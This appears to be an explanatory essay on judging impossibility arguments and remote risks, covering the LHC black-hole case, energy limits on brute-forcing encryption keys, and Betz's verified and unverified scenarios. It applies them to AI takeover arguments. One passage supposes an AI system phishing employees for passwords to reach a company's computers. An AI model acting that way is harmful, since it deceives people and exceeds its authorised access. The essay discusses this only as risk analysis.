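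If a theory fails, the feared event may become less likely. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people worried that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues calculated that even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument. But a low figure has some support, because the idea that the collider could make black holes at all came from speculative theories. If physicists were badly wrong about gravity at small scales, the collider might well make none.

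### Does this inflate every remote risk?

This method never gives a risk a probability of zero, so a small chance of a big enough disaster can seem to justify almost any precaution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking warnings of very large disasters seriously even on modest evidence, considers this objection, usually called "Pascal's mugging". It answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true, but the answer doesn't cover risks that really are remote.

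Ord and colleagues consider the risk that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. We can't rule this out, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an online essay, makes a similar point about lotteries. The draw may be fixed, but we have no more reason to think it is fixed for one player than for another, so our doubts about the lottery don't raise any player's chance of winning. The formula raises a probability only if the possible mistakes favour one outcome.

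More arguments also help. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, both fail only once in 10,000 cases. If the event would then have a 10% chance of happening, its overall probability is 0.001%. The later safety analysis for the Geneva collider combined three arguments: tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once; any that didn't would be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which seemed unlikely; and dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Combined arguments deserve more trust than a single extreme number. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind that analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be vastly greater than that.

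Past cases can also show that a forecaster's probability is too high. If we gave every proposed perpetual-motion machine a 0.1% chance of working, we would expect about one in a thousand to work. Inventors have probably proposed more than a thousand, and none has worked, so the right figure must be lower. This check requires a long record of similar claims, which nobody has for AI hardware.

### Guessing a key

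A threat model describes what an adversary could do and by what routes, so that defenders know what to protect. Claims of impossibility are useful here because they can eliminate a route. One of the clearest examples is the argument that nobody could find a 256-bit encryption key by trying every possibility:

1. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possible keys.
2. Each guess erases at least one bit, which at 300 K takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
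3. Trying every key therefore takes at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.
4. The Sun emits 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so this is roughly 3 × 10²² years of its output.

An attacker would on average find the key after trying half the possibilities, which makes no practical difference. Surroundings at 3 K would reduce the minimum energy a hundredfold, but it would still exceed all the energy the Sun will ever emit. In practice, an attack would need more than this minimum, because testing a key on a real computer erases far more than one bit.

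The result depends on key length. For a 128-bit key, the same calculation gives only about 10¹⁸ joules, which the world uses in roughly half a day. Thermodynamics therefore doesn't rule out trying every 128-bit key, although no present machine could do it.

The weak premise is that each guess erases a bit. A reversible computer could undo each failed guess and avoid the minimum energy. But by Lloyd's estimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter can perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, so a reversible computer with the mass of the Earth would still need some 60,000 years, even if each guess took only one operation. If Norton is right that every step of a computation must create entropy to be likely to finish, reversible computers have a minimum energy too.

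A quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3 × 10³⁸. The energy argument then fails too, because if each step used only the Landauer minimum, the total would be just 10¹⁸ joules. But the steps have to run one after another, which would take 10²² years at a billion steps per second. Dividing the search among many machines helps little, because a hundred machines are only ten times as fast as one. Finishing in ten years would take about 10⁴² machines.

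All this assumes that the attacker has to search. Nobody has proved that AES-256, the most widely used cipher with keys of this length, has no mathematical shortcut, though cryptographers have looked for one for more than 25 years. Shortcuts are known for other kinds of 256-bit key. For example, a large quantum computer running an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 could work out the elliptic-curve keys that many websites use to prove their identity. A badly chosen key is also weak. If software derives a 256-bit key from a random eight-character password, there are only about 7 × 10¹⁵ possible passwords, and an attacker who tries a billion a second can try them all in 77 days.

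An attacker could also steal the key, bribe someone who has it, or read the message on the recipient's screen. The energy argument rules out only trying every key, so it doesn't show that the messages are safe. It is still valuable to defenders, because they can stop paying for longer keys and spend the money on protecting the ones they have.

### What arguments about AI risk depend on

Some of the routes to catastrophe described in arguments about AI risk use technology that may not be possible. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a prediction by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a civilisation of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI divides the case for such predictions into two parts. The first, which it finds quite plausible, is that AI systems will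 improve very quickly once they automate AI research. The second, which it says hardly anyone has examined, is that enough of these systems could build almost anything within a few years.

It proposes a three-step procedure. Researchers would define a technology precisely, state what they assume about the AI systems (how many there are, how fast they think, what machinery they control), and estimate how long those systems would need to develop it. The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's work on energy. He designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robots could build, and found that it might double in size in a matter of weeks.

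Epoch AI reasons from a weaker case to answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. This reasoning can support a claim of possibility but cannot establish an impossibility, because smarter AIs might still succeed where expert-level ones could not.

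Other arguments don't depend on contested technology. An AI system could try to get access to a company's computers by sending employees convincing emails that ask for their passwords. Criminals do this every day, and language models can already write the emails. A proof that molecular assemblers are impossible would not make this method any less likely to work.

How much such a proof would reduce the overall risk depends on which routes to catastrophe need the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe could come about by any of three independent routes, with probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%. The total is 9.7%. If only the 2% route needs assemblers and they turn out to be impossible, the total falls to 7.9%. If every route needs them, it falls to zero. Critics of nanotechnology who think they have refuted the case for AI risk are assuming that every route needs assemblers.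 Someone who predicts a takeover within months of the first superhuman AI may well be assuming this too, because slower technologies would give people time to respond.

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Its online resource *But won't we run out of data* answers people who expect shortages of data or electricity to stop AI first. Humans learn from much less data than AI systems do, and the whole human body runs on about 100 watts, so neither shortage is a fundamental obstacle. This part of the case is strong because it relies on an existing example.

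It shows that efficient intelligence is possible, but not that engineers will achieve it soon. The page bases the second claim on trends, such as the rising energy efficiency of chips, and on humanity's "pretty strong track record" with things it knows to be possible. Fusion power makes that record less reassuring. Physicists have known since the 1930s that fusion powers the Sun, and engineers have been trying to build fusion power stations since the 1950s, but none yet supplies electricity to the grid.

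### Scenarios nobody has shown to be possible or impossible

Molecular assemblers that build diamond are one of many scenarios that nobody has either shown to be possible or refuted. The philosopher Gregor Betz has studied how to handle such scenarios, mostly in climate and energy forecasts. According to *Varieties of Possibility* (Betz 2009), forecasters will overlook real dangers if they count only scenarios shown to be possible, but will have to take wild speculation seriously if they count every scenario that nobody has refuted.

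His solution is to replace the single label with a distinction between verified possibilities, which someone has shown to be consistent with what we know, and unverified ones, which someone has described but nobody has verified or refuted. *What's the worst case?* (2019), a blog post on climate risk, summarises this distinction. Applied to AI, it gives three groups.

| Status | Example |
|---|---|
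| Verified | An attacker reads an encrypted message by stealing the key |
| Unverified | Molecular assemblers build large objects out of diamond |
| Unverified | An emulated human brain thinks a thousand times faster than a person |
| Refuted, if the laws hold | A machine at 300 K erases 10²¹ bits per joule over the long run |

*Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) lists mistakes that come from confusing these groups, including treating unverified scenarios as impossible. In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on computer models that left out an important process, the melting of polar ice sheets. Nobody had shown that a larger rise was impossible, but the panel gave only the range it had verified with those models. A company would make the same mistake if its threat model covered only the attacks testers had already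 seen an AI system carry out.

Another mistake is to conclude that an outcome is impossible because every known way of reaching it has failed. Betz's example is the claim that the Geneva collider was safe because no consistent theory had black holes that lasted and grew. Perhaps nobody had thought of the right theory. Any argument that works through a list of routes has this serious weakness. A limit derived from a physical law avoids it by also covering machines that nobody has imagined, provided they meet its conditions. For example, the energy argument about keys applies to every device that erases a bit per guess.

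Betz also warns against treating a scenario as possible merely because a model produced it, since a model with false assumptions can produce impossible results. Epoch AI's procedure can lead to this mistake. For example, a calculation that a million AI researchers could develop assemblers in three years would not verify that assemblers are possible if it assumed that the chemistry works. The procedure is most useful if the researchers also test that assumption, because an experiment could then move assemblers out of the unverified group.

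Betz and Ord disagree about when to use numerical probabilities. Betz thinks it is a mistake to turn experts' opinions into probabilities unless we have reason to believe the experts know about the particular question. By that standard, a 10% estimate of the chance that X happens if an argument fails is often only a guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that decision-makers have to use rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a decision.

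A forecaster often doesn't need an exact probability. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a defence that would certainly prevent a loss of $1 billion. The defence is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. If the company is 99% sure of an argument that the loss is impossible, it should buy the defence only if the chance of the loss would be above 10% if the argument failed. It doesn't have to decide whether that chance is 20% or 60%. If it can't tell whether the chance is above 10%, its money may be better spent on checking the argument.
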